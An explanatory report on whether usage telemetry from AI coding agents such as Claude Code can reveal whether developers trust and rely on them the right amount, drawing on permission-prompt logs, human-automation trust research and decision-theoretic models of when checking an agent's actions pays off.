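# Judging from usage data whether people trust AI agents the right amount

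## AI agents, permission prompts and the records they leave

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, it can run code, edit files or send messages to other programs. Programmers were the first to adopt agents, and two well-known products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, work inside a programmer's terminal or code editor. The user types an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent takes a series of actions in response. The period from the instruction to when the agent stops is called a turn.

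Some of those actions can do damage. For example, a shell command meant to tidy a folder can delete everything in it. These products therefore put a check between what the agent proposes and what the computer does. The simplest check is the permission prompt, which lets the user allow or refuse one action. Users can loosen this check. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's permission modes, Manual mode prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The acceptEdits mode allows file edits without a prompt but still requires approval for most other commands. In Auto mode, a second AI model reviews each action and allows or blocks it in the user's place. In bypass mode, a form of full auto-approve, nearly everything runs without a prompt.

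The product automatically records all this clicking and switching, and such records of use are called telemetry. From telemetry, a company can work out how often users approve the agent's actions, how often they interrupt it and how long they let it run. These numbers might show whether people trust the agent too much, too little or about the right amount, but that depends first on what the records contain.

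### One session, event by event

Anthropic publishes the full list of fields that Claude Code can export through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for telemetry data. The export is off until a customer turns it on, and the data goes to the customer's own systems. (Anthropic collects separate operational telemetry for itself.) The list therefore shows what data an employer, or a researcher working with one, could obtain.

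A developer might start in Manual mode and ask the agent to fix a bug in how a program reads dates and get the tests passing.

| What happens | What the export holds |
| --- | --- |
| The developer types the instruction | A `user_prompt` event with the length of the text; the text itself only if the customer has switched that on |
| The agent reads some files | A `tool_decision` event for each, marked `accept`, with the source `config`: nobody had to answer a prompt |
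| The agent asks to edit a file, and a prompt appears | No event for the prompt; an optional trace gives the time spent waiting for an answer |
| The developer picks "Yes" | `tool_decision`, `accept`, source `user_temporary` |
| The agent asks to run the tests, and the developer picks the "don't ask again" option | `tool_decision`, `accept`, source `user_permanent`; later test runs under the new rule carry `config` |
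| The agent asks to delete a folder, and the developer picks "No" | `tool_decision`, `reject`, source `user_reject` (or `user_abort`, if the developer closes the prompt without answering) |
| The developer switches to acceptEdits | `permission_mode_changed`, with the old mode, the new mode and the trigger |
| The developer stops the agent midway and types a correction | No event for the stop; a new `user_prompt` for the correction |
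| The agent asks, in plain text, which of two date formats to use | No event for the question as such; an `assistant_response` with its length |
| The agent finishes | No event for the end of the turn; the optional trace gives the turn's duration |

The most important event here is `tool_decision`, and its source needs careful interpretation. The value `config` covers project settings, the user's own standing rules, company policy, the active permission mode, a grant from earlier in the session, and tools that the product treats as safe. Anthropic notes that the event doesn't indicate which of these applied. Suppose the session above had 20 actions, of which 15 were accepted through `config` and 5 reached the developer, who allowed 4. Counting every `accept` gives an acceptance rate of 19 out of 20, or 95%. To measure the developer's choices at the prompt, we should count only the 5 prompts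 the developer answered, which gives 4 out of 5, or 80%.

Even the values that name the user can cover different events. `user_temporary` covers both a one-time yes and the much broader permission for the agent to edit files for the rest of the session. How often `user_permanent` appears depends on the kind of session. It appears once, when the choice is made, if a person is working in the terminal, but again at every later match if another program drives the agent. The attribute that distinguishes the two kinds of session is off by default. Until version 2.1.216, Claude Code also reported a prompt request that failed for technical reasons as `user_reject`, so a team's recorded refusals could fall after an upgrade even if nobody behaved differently.

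In plan mode, the agent researches the task and proposes a plan before it edits anything. With a single keypress, the developer can then answer "Yes, and use auto mode", which approves the plan and also gives up the permission prompts that would have followed. The record of this mode change includes its trigger, `exit_plan_mode`, but can't show whether the developer cared about the mode or just liked the plan.

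Interruptions are the biggest gap in the export. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study by a company that joins Claude Code telemetry to its clients' GitHub records, had to reconstruct turns from minute-by-minute signs of activity. It counts a turn as over when the next minute of human input begins, and it lists as a limitation that it can't distinguish a user interrupting the agent from one giving it more context. In a study of trust, those are nearly opposite events. A customer could fill some of the gap with hooks, which are scripts that run at set moments in a session. But according to Anthropic's 2025 hooks documentation, the hook for a finished response doesn't run after a user interrupt, so an interruption would show up only as a missing record.

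Other agents keep similar records. Cowork, another Anthropic agent, exports the same list of decision sources. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex logs a decision and its source in much the same way. *Interrupt Hooks in Codex CLI v0.150.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a hook for interruptions that Codex gained in August 2026.

### What the fields leave out

The waiting time in the optional trace is the best available evidence of whether a developer read the prompt before allowing an edit. It is better at showing that a prompt went unread than that it was read. Someone who allows a forty-line shell command in a third of a second did not read it, but someone who takes two minutes may have studied it or may have been doing something else.

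It is just as hard to tell whether the user is at their desk. Claude Code exports a count of active time, split between the user's keyboard activity and the program's own work, and Jellyfish Research bases its measure of supervision on the user's share. A developer who watches every line of output without typing scores close to zero on that measure. Many users are elsewhere, though. The first example in Anthropic's guide to hooks is a desktop alert that calls the user back when the agent is waiting, which they can rely on "instead of watching the terminal".

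The export doesn't record what the developer expected. It includes an event for a short survey in which users rate how the agent is doing, but that rating covers a session. Comparing expectations with outcomes would require a forecast about a single action, such as "this command will do what I want, nine times in ten".

The export also records little about outcomes. The `success` field in a `tool_result` event means only that the tool ran without an error, so an edit that introduces a bug can still count as a success. The export counts lines changed, commits (saved sets of changes) and pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a shared project), but an analyst needs other systems to find out whether a colleague later discarded the work or whether it broke something. With the right setting on, the export includes each commit's identifier, which the analyst can use to follow the commit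 through the project's history. The analyst has no similar way to find out what the user was thinking.

By default, the export omits the arguments of each action, so the log records that the developer refused a shell command but not which command it was. Anyone who wants to know whether users refuse the right things has to turn that detail on, and the database will then contain people's commands, file paths and occasionally passwords.

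### Trust, reliance and reliability

Trust, reliance and reliability are easy to confuse. Trust is the user's belief about how far they can depend on the agent. Reliance is behaviour, such as letting an action go ahead without checking it. Reliability is how often the agent does the task properly. People's trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's reliability at the task in hand.

Telemetry is mostly a record of reliance. Trust is one cause of reliance among several, and the two come apart in ordinary life.

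A developer can rely heavily on an agent she trusts very little. For example, she may think the agent is careless with databases and have told her colleagues so. But her release is due at 6:00, and at 5:20 she allows everything the agent proposes because checking would take an hour. Her log then shows a run of `accept` events with short waits, much like the log of someone who trusts the agent completely.

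A programmer may think an agent would write his parser perfectly well, but write it himself because he likes writing parsers. His agent log would be nearly empty, so anyone who treated use as a proxy for trust would mistake him for a sceptic.

Both explanations leave out the agent's reliability, and no one can judge whether a user's trust is right or wrong without knowing it. Two users who approve every action have identical approval records, even if one user's agent errs once in ten thousand actions and the other's errs once in twenty. The first user is probably saving time, while the second is likely to run into problems.

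### The February 2026 report

The largest public attempt to learn from such records is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Miles McCain, Thomas Millar and eighteen co-authors published on February 18, 2026. It draws on data from Claude Code, where Anthropic can link requests together and follow whole sessions. It also uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as a single file edit.

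The two sources partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Claude Code provides complete sessions, but from one product that people use overwhelmingly for software. The API covers thousands of customers in many trades, but Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate calls into a session, so the researchers had to judge each call using only the conversation included with it. Sampling by call also overrepresents agents that make many calls, so an agent that edits files two hundred times in an afternoon is far more likely to appear in the sample than one that sends a single email. The API data won't show whether a customer's staff review the agent's work later. The researchers also can't separate real work from tests, and they suspect that many of the most alarming actions in the sample were security evaluations.

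Anthropic's model Claude sorted the sessions and calls into categories. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, though they checked the method against internal data where they could. Unlike the customers' export, the Claude Code part separates turns that the user interrupted from turns in which the agent stopped to ask a question, so Anthropic can evidently see more of this than its customers can. Anthropic has since published a further study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, which it presents as building on the earlier work on autonomy.

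The February report finds that people gradually hand over more as they gain experience, which it interprets as "a steady accumulation of trust". It also argues that models could handle more independence than users give them, which it calls a deployment overhang. That would mean people trust the agent too little. Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argued, partly from approval records, that many users click through permission prompts by reflex, which would mean they rely on the agent too much. Both could be true, since someone can be too timid about which jobs to hand over and too careless at each prompt. But the same company drew both conclusions from records of the same product, and those records alone don't settle how far either holds.

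### Defaults and oversight rules

Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for new sessions on most of its subscription plans from August 14, citing usage data, an experiment on paid testers and several security evaluations. By November, its documentation listed auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. A high approval count doesn't show whether this change removed a useful check, because one would expect a high count whether users were approving by reflex or quickly telling harmless commands from dangerous ones. If they were approving by reflex, the check had mostly stopped working; otherwise it was valuable, and the automated check has to do better than the users did.

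The change also reduces the evidence available. Actions settled by the permission mode have the source `config` in the log, so the more people work in auto mode, the fewer logged decisions were made by a person.

The same uncertainty affects rules on human oversight. The February report advises against requiring a human to approve every action, because such requirements "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It suggests that regulators ask instead whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and step in. The question is sensible, but it comes from a company that sells the agent and holds most of the data. A regulator who accepts the advice needs a way to distinguish users who stopped approving actions because they are watching the agent from those who stopped watching, and the records of both can be identical in the export that Claude Code's customers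 receive.

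## What calibrated trust is and what would show it

Most of the vocabulary for trust in machines comes from research on autopilots, ships and factories. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of that research, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or mechanical, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. It too distinguishes trust from reliance.

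### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust fits a machine. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Resolution is poor when a large change in reliability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or aspect of the machine. Someone with high functional specificity trusts different functions to different degrees, and someone with high temporal specificity adjusts their trust from moment to moment as the machine does better or worse.

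Suppose a coding agent is good at writing tests and bad at changing databases. Of every 1,000 edits it proposes to test files, 1 is a bad action, meaning one the developer would refuse if fully informed. Of every 1,000 database changes it proposes, 50 are bad. Test edits make up nine-tenths of its proposed actions and database changes make up the rest, so the overall share of bad actions, *q*, is about 6 in 1,000. Four developers each have their own estimate of these rates.

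| Developer | Estimated bad test edits per 1,000 (true rate: 1) | Estimated bad database changes per 1,000 (true rate: 50) | How the trust fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1 | 50 | Calibrated for both tasks |
| Ben | 5 | 250 | Distrust, but good resolution |
| Carla | 5 | 7 | Poor resolution |
| Dilip | 6 | 6 | No functional specificity |

Ben thinks the agent is five times worse than it is, but he knows exactly how the two jobs compare. Carla knows that database changes are riskier, but she thinks the two jobs differ in reliability by less than half, when they actually differ fiftyfold. Dilip has a single, correct figure for the whole agent. He would look perfectly calibrated on a questionnaire that asked only about overall reliability, although he underestimates the risk of a database change by a factor of eight.

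Even Ana could misjudge the agent as its error rate changes. Perhaps 10 in 1,000 database changes are bad early in a session and 90 in 1,000 are bad late in a long one, when the agent has lost track of earlier decisions. If half the changes fall in each period, her estimate of 50 in 1,000 matches the average but is too high early and too low late. Her estimate would also be out of date whenever the vendor replaced the underlying model.

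Experiments also show poor resolution. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowd workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and showed some of them the verdict of a classifier that was right 87% of the time. They told one group the true figure and other groups that it was 70%, 60% or 50%. People followed the classifier slightly less as the claimed accuracy fell. But even people who were told 50%, no better than chance, followed it more often than people who were given no figure. This difference disappeared when Lai and Tan added that 50% meant being correct 5 times out of 10. They call the share of verdicts that people followed "trust", but in Lee and See's terms it is reliance, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of what people believed.

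### Misuse and disuse

Lee and See describe inappropriate reliance with two terms from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation inappropriately, usually because the user has unknowingly broken an assumption on which its safe use depends. Disuse is rejecting automation that could have done the job. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Their examples of disuse include operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

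Misuse of our coding agent might mean running its database changes without reading them, and disuse might mean writing every test by hand. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse and distrust to disuse, but not always, as the examples of the developer with the 6:00 release and the programmer who liked writing parsers show.

An analyst can't call a particular amount of checking too little without knowing how much would have been enough. So although misuse and disuse are things people do, they may not be easier to find in a log than overtrust and distrust.

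### How much checking is enough

The psychologist Neville Moray raised this problem about complacency, which operators are often accused of when they stop watching their instruments. An operator with many instruments can't watch them all, so they have to sample. The best rate for checking an instrument that rarely fails may be very low. Someone who checks at exactly that rate will seem inattentive and will sometimes miss a failure, so neither low monitoring nor a missed failure is enough to show complacency. The investigator has to work out the best rate first and then show that the operator fell below it. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, Moray and Inagaki (2000) add that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

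*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* first calculates the optimal pattern of looking in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and then measures the efficiency of the patterns participants actually used. The optimal pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from earlier experiments, participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. Lee and See report another awkward result, from a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others.

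A simple benchmark for permission prompts can be derived from four quantities: the chance *p* that a proposed action is bad, the loss *L* if a bad action runs, the time and effort *c* that checking takes, and the chance *d* that a check catches a bad action.

If the developer skips the check, the expected cost is *pL*. If she checks, she pays *c* and still suffers the faults that the check misses, so the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Skipping is cheaper when

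*pL* < *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *d*)*L* from both sides leaves *pdL* < *c*, so she should skip the check when

*p* < *c*/(*dL*)

Suppose a check takes 12 seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour, so *c* = $0.20, and a bad action takes 50 minutes to repair, so *L* = $50. If the check catches every fault (*d* = 1), the threshold is 0.20/50 = 0.4%, or 1 action in 250. If it catches only half (*d* = 0.5), the threshold doubles to 0.8%. A worse check justifies less checking because a check that misses half the faults saves half as much on average, so an action must be twice as likely to be bad before the check is worth the 12 seconds.

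If a check catches fewer than 1 fault in 250, checking is never worthwhile under these assumptions, even when the action is certain to be bad. A developer who can't read database code is close to this case when a prompt shows her forty lines of it. If she can only study the prompt or click "Yes", clicking is reasonable, and the problem is the prompt. She could also refuse, or ask a colleague who can read the code.

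We assume for simplicity that a bad test edit and a bad database change each cost $50. At the 0.4% threshold, Ana would check database changes but not test edits. Ben, Carla and Dilip would check everything, because each estimates every risk at 0.5% or more. Over 1,000 actions, Ana would spend $20 on checks and lose about $45 to bad test edits, while the others would each spend $200 on checks.

At the 0.8% threshold, Ben now does exactly what Ana does, although he thinks the agent is five times worse than it is. Carla and Dilip check nothing and lose about $295 per 1,000 actions. Ana's and Ben's costs are about $190, including the database faults that their imperfect checks miss. Dilip's belief was the same in both cases, yet he checked far too much in one and far too little in the other. In each case, the four different sets of beliefs produced at most two different logs.

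A log can also stay the same when trust changes. Suppose the agent improves at database work, from 50 bad changes in 1,000 to 5. Ana should trust it much more, but its 0.5% error rate is still above the 0.4% threshold, so she should keep checking every database change. An analyst who saw no change in her behaviour would be wrong to conclude that she hadn't noticed the improvement.

The threshold is only as accurate as its inputs, and the loss varies most. If a bad database change would cost $5,000, the threshold at *d* = 1 falls to 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. The formula also leaves out good actions that a developer refuses by mistake after checking, which make checking less attractive. However, it makes sense for new users to check more than the formula suggests, because checking is how people learn the agent's error rates.

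### Relying the right amount on the wrong actions

So far we've treated all database changes as equally risky. But some changes look wrong, and a skilled reviewer can use that to judge which are riskier. This skill is called discrimination, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure it separately from the amount of reliance.

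Their framework describes a person who has their own answer, sees an AI's answer and submits one of the two. The person's reliance level is the probability that they submit the AI's answer when the two differ. Cases where the answers agree don't count, because nobody can tell whose answer the person followed.

Guo and colleagues then compare four scores:

- the baseline, *R*₀, which is the better of always following the AI and never following it
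- the benchmark, *R*, which an ideal decision-maker would get by judging the chances correctly and picking the better answer each time
- the constrained benchmark, *R*ₘ, which the same ideal decision-maker would get if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did
- the person's actual score, *B*

The reliance loss, (*R* − *R*ₘ)/(*R* − *R*₀), measures how much a person loses by following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss, (*R*ₘ − *B*)/(*R* − *R*₀), measures how much they lose by following it on the wrong occasions. Both are fractions of *R* − *R*₀, the most a person could gain by combining the two sets of answers.

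For example, a person and an AI might disagree on 10 questions, with the AI right on 6 and the person right on 4. Always following the AI would score 6 and choosing correctly every time would score 10, so there are 4 points to gain. The person follows the AI 7 times and is right to do so 5 times. They keep their own answer 3 times and are right to do so twice, for a total score of 7. A perfect chooser who had to follow the AI 7 times would score 9. The person lost 1 of the 4 available points by following the AI once too often, a reliance loss of 25%. They lost another 2 points by following it on the wrong questions, a discrimination loss of 50%.

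Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). About 100 crowd workers in each condition answered 20 multiple-choice questions from a prep book for the US law-school admission test. The AI got 65% of them right, close to the 67% that unaided people had scored in a pilot. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did 20.1% better, in relative terms, than people working alone. Adding an explanation brought no significant further gain. When the AI was wrong, an explanation of its top answer made people less accurate, and Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations increased blind trust.

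The reanalysis suggests that getting people to follow the AI less would have achieved very little. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have in every condition, but Guo and colleagues found that the reliance loss was very small. They plot the losses on a chart without printing values. Most of the shortfall was discrimination loss, because people accepted the AI's answers on the wrong questions.

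The main calculation probably exaggerates that result because Guo and colleagues score the ideal decision-maker on the same data it learns from, which gives it some hindsight that no participant had. When they repeated the analysis with a coarser method that limits this advantage, discrimination loss was still the main source of loss.

In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, by contrast, people were right 51.1% of the time when working alone and 74.6% of the time when they saw the classifier's verdict and its true accuracy. The classifier alone scored 87%. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed this experiment, they found that even an ideal decision-maker could barely improve on always following the classifier, because the people's own answers added so little. Discrimination is most useful when the user knows something the AI doesn't. Reviewing code in a language that the agent knows better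 than the developer does may be more like judging the hotel reviews than answering the law-school questions.

The framework doesn't transfer directly to permission prompts. It assumes that people form their own answer before they see the AI's, but a developer facing a prompt usually doesn't have an alternative command in mind, and if she does, the log doesn't record it. The nearest equivalent is a pair of rates, the share of good actions she allows and the share of bad actions she refuses. Suppose two developers each see the same 100 database changes, 5 of them bad, and each refuses 5. One refuses the 5 bad changes, while the other refuses 5 good ones and allows the bad ones, which cause $250 worth of damage. Both have an approval rate of 95%, the same as a perfect reviewer would have.

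### When there is no right answer to match

Everything above assumes that each action is either good or bad and that someone could find out which. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers rely on this assumption far too widely. They describe a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust matched the tool's reliability at measuring paths, but we can infer almost nothing from that about whether the decision was good. Waiting, turning back or asking someone more experienced might all have been better.

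Benk and Sokol's objection has three parts. First, calibration requires someone who can say which outputs are correct, and for many decisions nobody can. Second, it requires a stable standard, but an AI can change what its users believe and want during the work, and the standard changes with them. Third, it assumes the goals and options are already known, when working those out is often the hard part. They say the framework of Guo and colleagues works "because, and only when, the decision problem is already settled".

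Many individual agent actions meet these conditions. For example, there is a definite answer to whether a command deletes files outside the project folder, or whether a database change loses any rows. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, so this reply mostly shows where their objection applies. The objection is much stronger when a developer asks the agent to make a checkout page easier to use. She may not know what she wants until she sees the agent's first attempt, and by then her idea of a bad edit may have changed.

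The choice of a permission mode falls somewhere in between. Benk and Sokol distinguish a first-order decision, such as which path to take, from a second-order decision about how to make such choices. Answering one prompt is a first-order decision, while switching to auto mode is a second-order one. The developer switches before she knows which actions will follow, and no single action can prove that she was right or wrong to do so. An analyst could still compare the average risk of the actions the mode lets through with the threshold, but would have to estimate what those actions will be.

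### What an analyst would have to measure

To judge whether Dilip trusts the agent's database changes the right amount, an analyst would need to know how often those changes are bad, measured separately from the tests and for the current version of the model. The analyst would also have to ask Dilip how often he thinks they are bad.

Judging Dilip's reliance also requires knowing the stakes and the cost of checking. The loss from a bad change depends on facts outside the agent's records, such as whether the company has a recent backup. Even a long wait at the prompt doesn't show how likely Dilip was to spot a fault, and the threshold for relying on the agent without checking depends on that likelihood as much as on the cost of checking.

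An analyst needs to measure how developers respond to good and bad actions separately, and bad actions are rare. If 1 test edit in 1,000 is bad, someone would have to sort about 20,000 edits to find 20 bad ones. Researchers can get around this with planted tests, cases with a known right answer mixed in among the ordinary ones.

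## Measuring trust with questionnaires, experiments and statistical models

The simplest way to find out whether people trust an agent is to ask them. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes trust as a latent variable, meaning that researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it. The paper sorts existing measures into self-report, behaviour and physiology. Physiological signals such as heart rate respond to stress whether or not trust has changed, so they are of limited use here. Most of the relevant evidence comes from questionnaires, experiments that compare people's answers with their behaviour, and models that infer people's beliefs from their behaviour.

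### The Jian, Bisantz and Drury scale

The most widely used questionnaire is a set of 12 statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It comes from a report for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements are positive, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is dependable", and five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Researchers usually reverse the scores on the negative statements and average all 12.

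Scores on the scale depend on how well a system performs. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) gave 270 people a short story about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that had performed well or badly. The virtual assistant's average trust score was 5.03 when it had found the customer a good phone plan and 3.38 when it had found a bad one. A statistical model that included the trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in whether people said they would follow the system. But the participants only read about a system and did not have to rely on one.

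The scale's developers started by grouping words that people associate with trust. Expert reviewers at George Mason University's database of human–robot interaction scales say that the developers didn't report how they turned those words into statements, and that it is unclear whether they tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*.

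Averaging all the answers into a single score is also questionable. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and found that the ratings fitted two dimensions, one for trust and one for distrust, rather than a single dimension running from distrust to trust. McGrath and colleagues also found two. Suppose one user answers 4 to everything, while another gives all seven positive statements a 6, four of the negative ones a 7 and the last a 6. With the negative statements reverse-scored, both average exactly 4, but the first user has no strong opinion and the second is both impressed and alarmed. The second user's view seems quite reasonable for someone whose agent writes excellent tests but occasionally ruins a database.

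Results are also difficult to compare across studies. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the wording of the trust questionnaires they use, and researchers rarely retest a questionnaire after changing it. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compared the Jian scale with another trust questionnaire and concluded that the two measure different things.

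The biggest problem with using a questionnaire to judge calibration is that it measures trust in different units from the agent's reliability. An average of 5.2 out of 7 can't be compared with 50 bad database changes in 1,000. The scale could show that Dilip trusts the agent more than Ana does, but not that he trusts it too much. In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) designed a game to solve this problem. The player sorts puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt with a robot that can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of them, and chooses what share of the work to give it. The belt stops every 20 pieces so that the player can report how much they trust the robot and their own ability. The robot's capability and the player's reliance are both measured as percentages.

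Stopping work every few minutes to answer 12 questions is impractical, so McGrath and colleagues also developed a three-item version. But answering even a short questionnaire may change what people do next, a possibility Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) discuss as the question-behaviour effect.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

The classic experiments on trust and behaviour used a simulated pasteurisation plant. In *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (1992), John Lee and Neville Moray let participants run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. Participants rated how much they trusted the plant, which sometimes developed faults. Trust fell when a fault occurred and recovered afterwards. But trust alone didn't explain when people switched between manual and automatic control, and Lee and Moray suggested that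 the choice also depended on how well people thought they could do the job themselves.

They tested this in *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (1994), using the same kind of plant and collecting ratings of both trust and self-confidence. In outline, their model was

use of automation now = *a* × (use last time) + *b* × (trust − self-confidence) + *c* × (individual bias) + error

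The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers. In general, people used the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and took manual control when the opposite was true. The percentages somewhat overstate the support for the theory, because the model also includes habit and personal preference, and past behaviour predicts much of later behaviour.

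Later experiments support the main finding. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) found that participants in a simulated warehouse used automation more when their trust in it was higher and their self-confidence was lower. In a later experiment on detecting hostile ships, use also depended on how heavy the workload felt.

This means we can't infer trust directly from reliance. Suppose that two developers, Erin and Femi, rate the agent and themselves out of 100 for database work. Erin gives the agent 40 and herself 30, so she hands the work over. Femi gives the agent 80 and himself 90, so he does it by hand. Erin relies on the agent more than Femi does, although she trusts it half as much. At best, we can infer from her log that her trust is higher than her self-confidence, but not how high either is.

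Changes in usage over time are just as ambiguous. If Femi's company moves him to an unfamiliar kind of database, his rating of himself might fall to 60. He would start handing work to the agent, and an analyst might report that his trust in it had grown, even though it had stayed at 80. The "steady accumulation of trust" that Anthropic's February report describes in its usage data could partly reflect similar changes in users' confidence in themselves.

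Self-confidence can also be wrong. Patton describes a 1995 study by Riley in which people's self-confidence influenced their use of automation but poorly reflected their actual competence. So a developer could judge the agent accurately and still rely on it too much because she underestimates herself.

### How weak the link is

Patton also reviewed studies that had measured both reported trust and observed reliance. The review lists 25 correlations from ten studies. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures rise together in perfect step, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The average was 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.27 and a range from −0.23 to 0.71. (Patton's discussion gives the average as 0.13, and weighting the listed values by the number of participants gives about 0.16, but nothing important depends on the difference.)

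A correlation of 0.15 means that trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in reliance. If both measures follow a normal distribution and we pick two people at random, there is about a 55% chance that the one who reports more trust also relies more, compared with 50% if trust and reliance were unrelated.

The spread of the 25 correlations matters as much as their average. Eight are negative, including all three from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, where people who trusted the automation more used it slightly less. The highest, 0.71, comes from an experiment with six people. To use reliance as a stand-in for trust, an analyst would need to know which of these situations a product's users resemble, and would have to measure trust to find out.

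Trust and reliance may still be related. Most of these figures compare different people, and noisy measurement makes any correlation look weaker than it is. When experimenters change the automation's reliability, trust and reliance tend to move in the same direction, though not equally. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. A vendor that improved its agent and saw only a small increase in reliance could therefore underestimate how much its users' trust had grown.

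Combining data from different groups can be misleading. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice, with an overall correlation of 0.425. But within each of the three groups that received different explanations, the correlation was negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35), though the −0.17 could easily be due to chance. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A company could see the same effect if it pooled data from users of different permission modes.

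The same seems to hold for professionals. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) put 17 US military aviators through a simulated multitasking exercise. The type of task and the workload predicted how much the aviators used the automation, but their general tendency to trust technology and their Jian-scale ratings after each trial did not. With such a small sample, the study could have missed a modest effect of trust, but it would probably have detected a strong one.

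People can rely on AI more or less than their trust in it would suggest. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more, partly because of social barriers to asking a person. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes people who rated an AI moral adviser as highly trustworthy but had little intention of relying on it.

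Some studies report a closer link. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) found a correlation of 0.44 between trust and how often people used generative AI. But people reported their own frequency of use, and those who like AI may overstate both their trust and their use. The same caution applies to the 2026 surveys of developers.

Where people look may be a better clue to how much they trust automation than whether they use it. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and eye movements towards the automation, so people who trusted it more tended to watch it less. But that average comes from only two studies, one with 35 people and the other with 6, and a coding agent's log doesn't record eye movements.

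### Models that infer a hidden state

A statistical model may be able to estimate hidden trust from several visible signs at once. Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek's *OPTIMo* (2015) does this for a person supervising a robot, using the robot's performance, the supervisor's interventions and the supervisor's occasional reports of their own trust. At each step, the model predicts the new level of trust from the old level and the robot's latest performance, then revises the prediction to fit what the supervisor did or reported. The output is a probability distribution over levels of trust. Xu and Dudek trained a separate model for each person and tested the models on data from a group of roboticists, comparing the estimates with the roboticists' own trust reports.

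A simplified version shows how the revision works. Suppose a user has either high or low trust, and we initially consider each equally likely. High-trust users approve an edit without opening it 90% of the time, and low-trust users do so 60% of the time. After one such approval, the probability of high trust is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. After five in a row, it is 88%.

That 88% depends on the approval rates of 90% and 60%. OPTIMo can learn such rates because its users report their trust, but an analyst with only a log has to assume them. If a deadline makes low-trust users also approve 90% of edits without opening them, an approval is equally likely whether trust is high or low. The estimate then stays at 50%, however many approvals the log contains.

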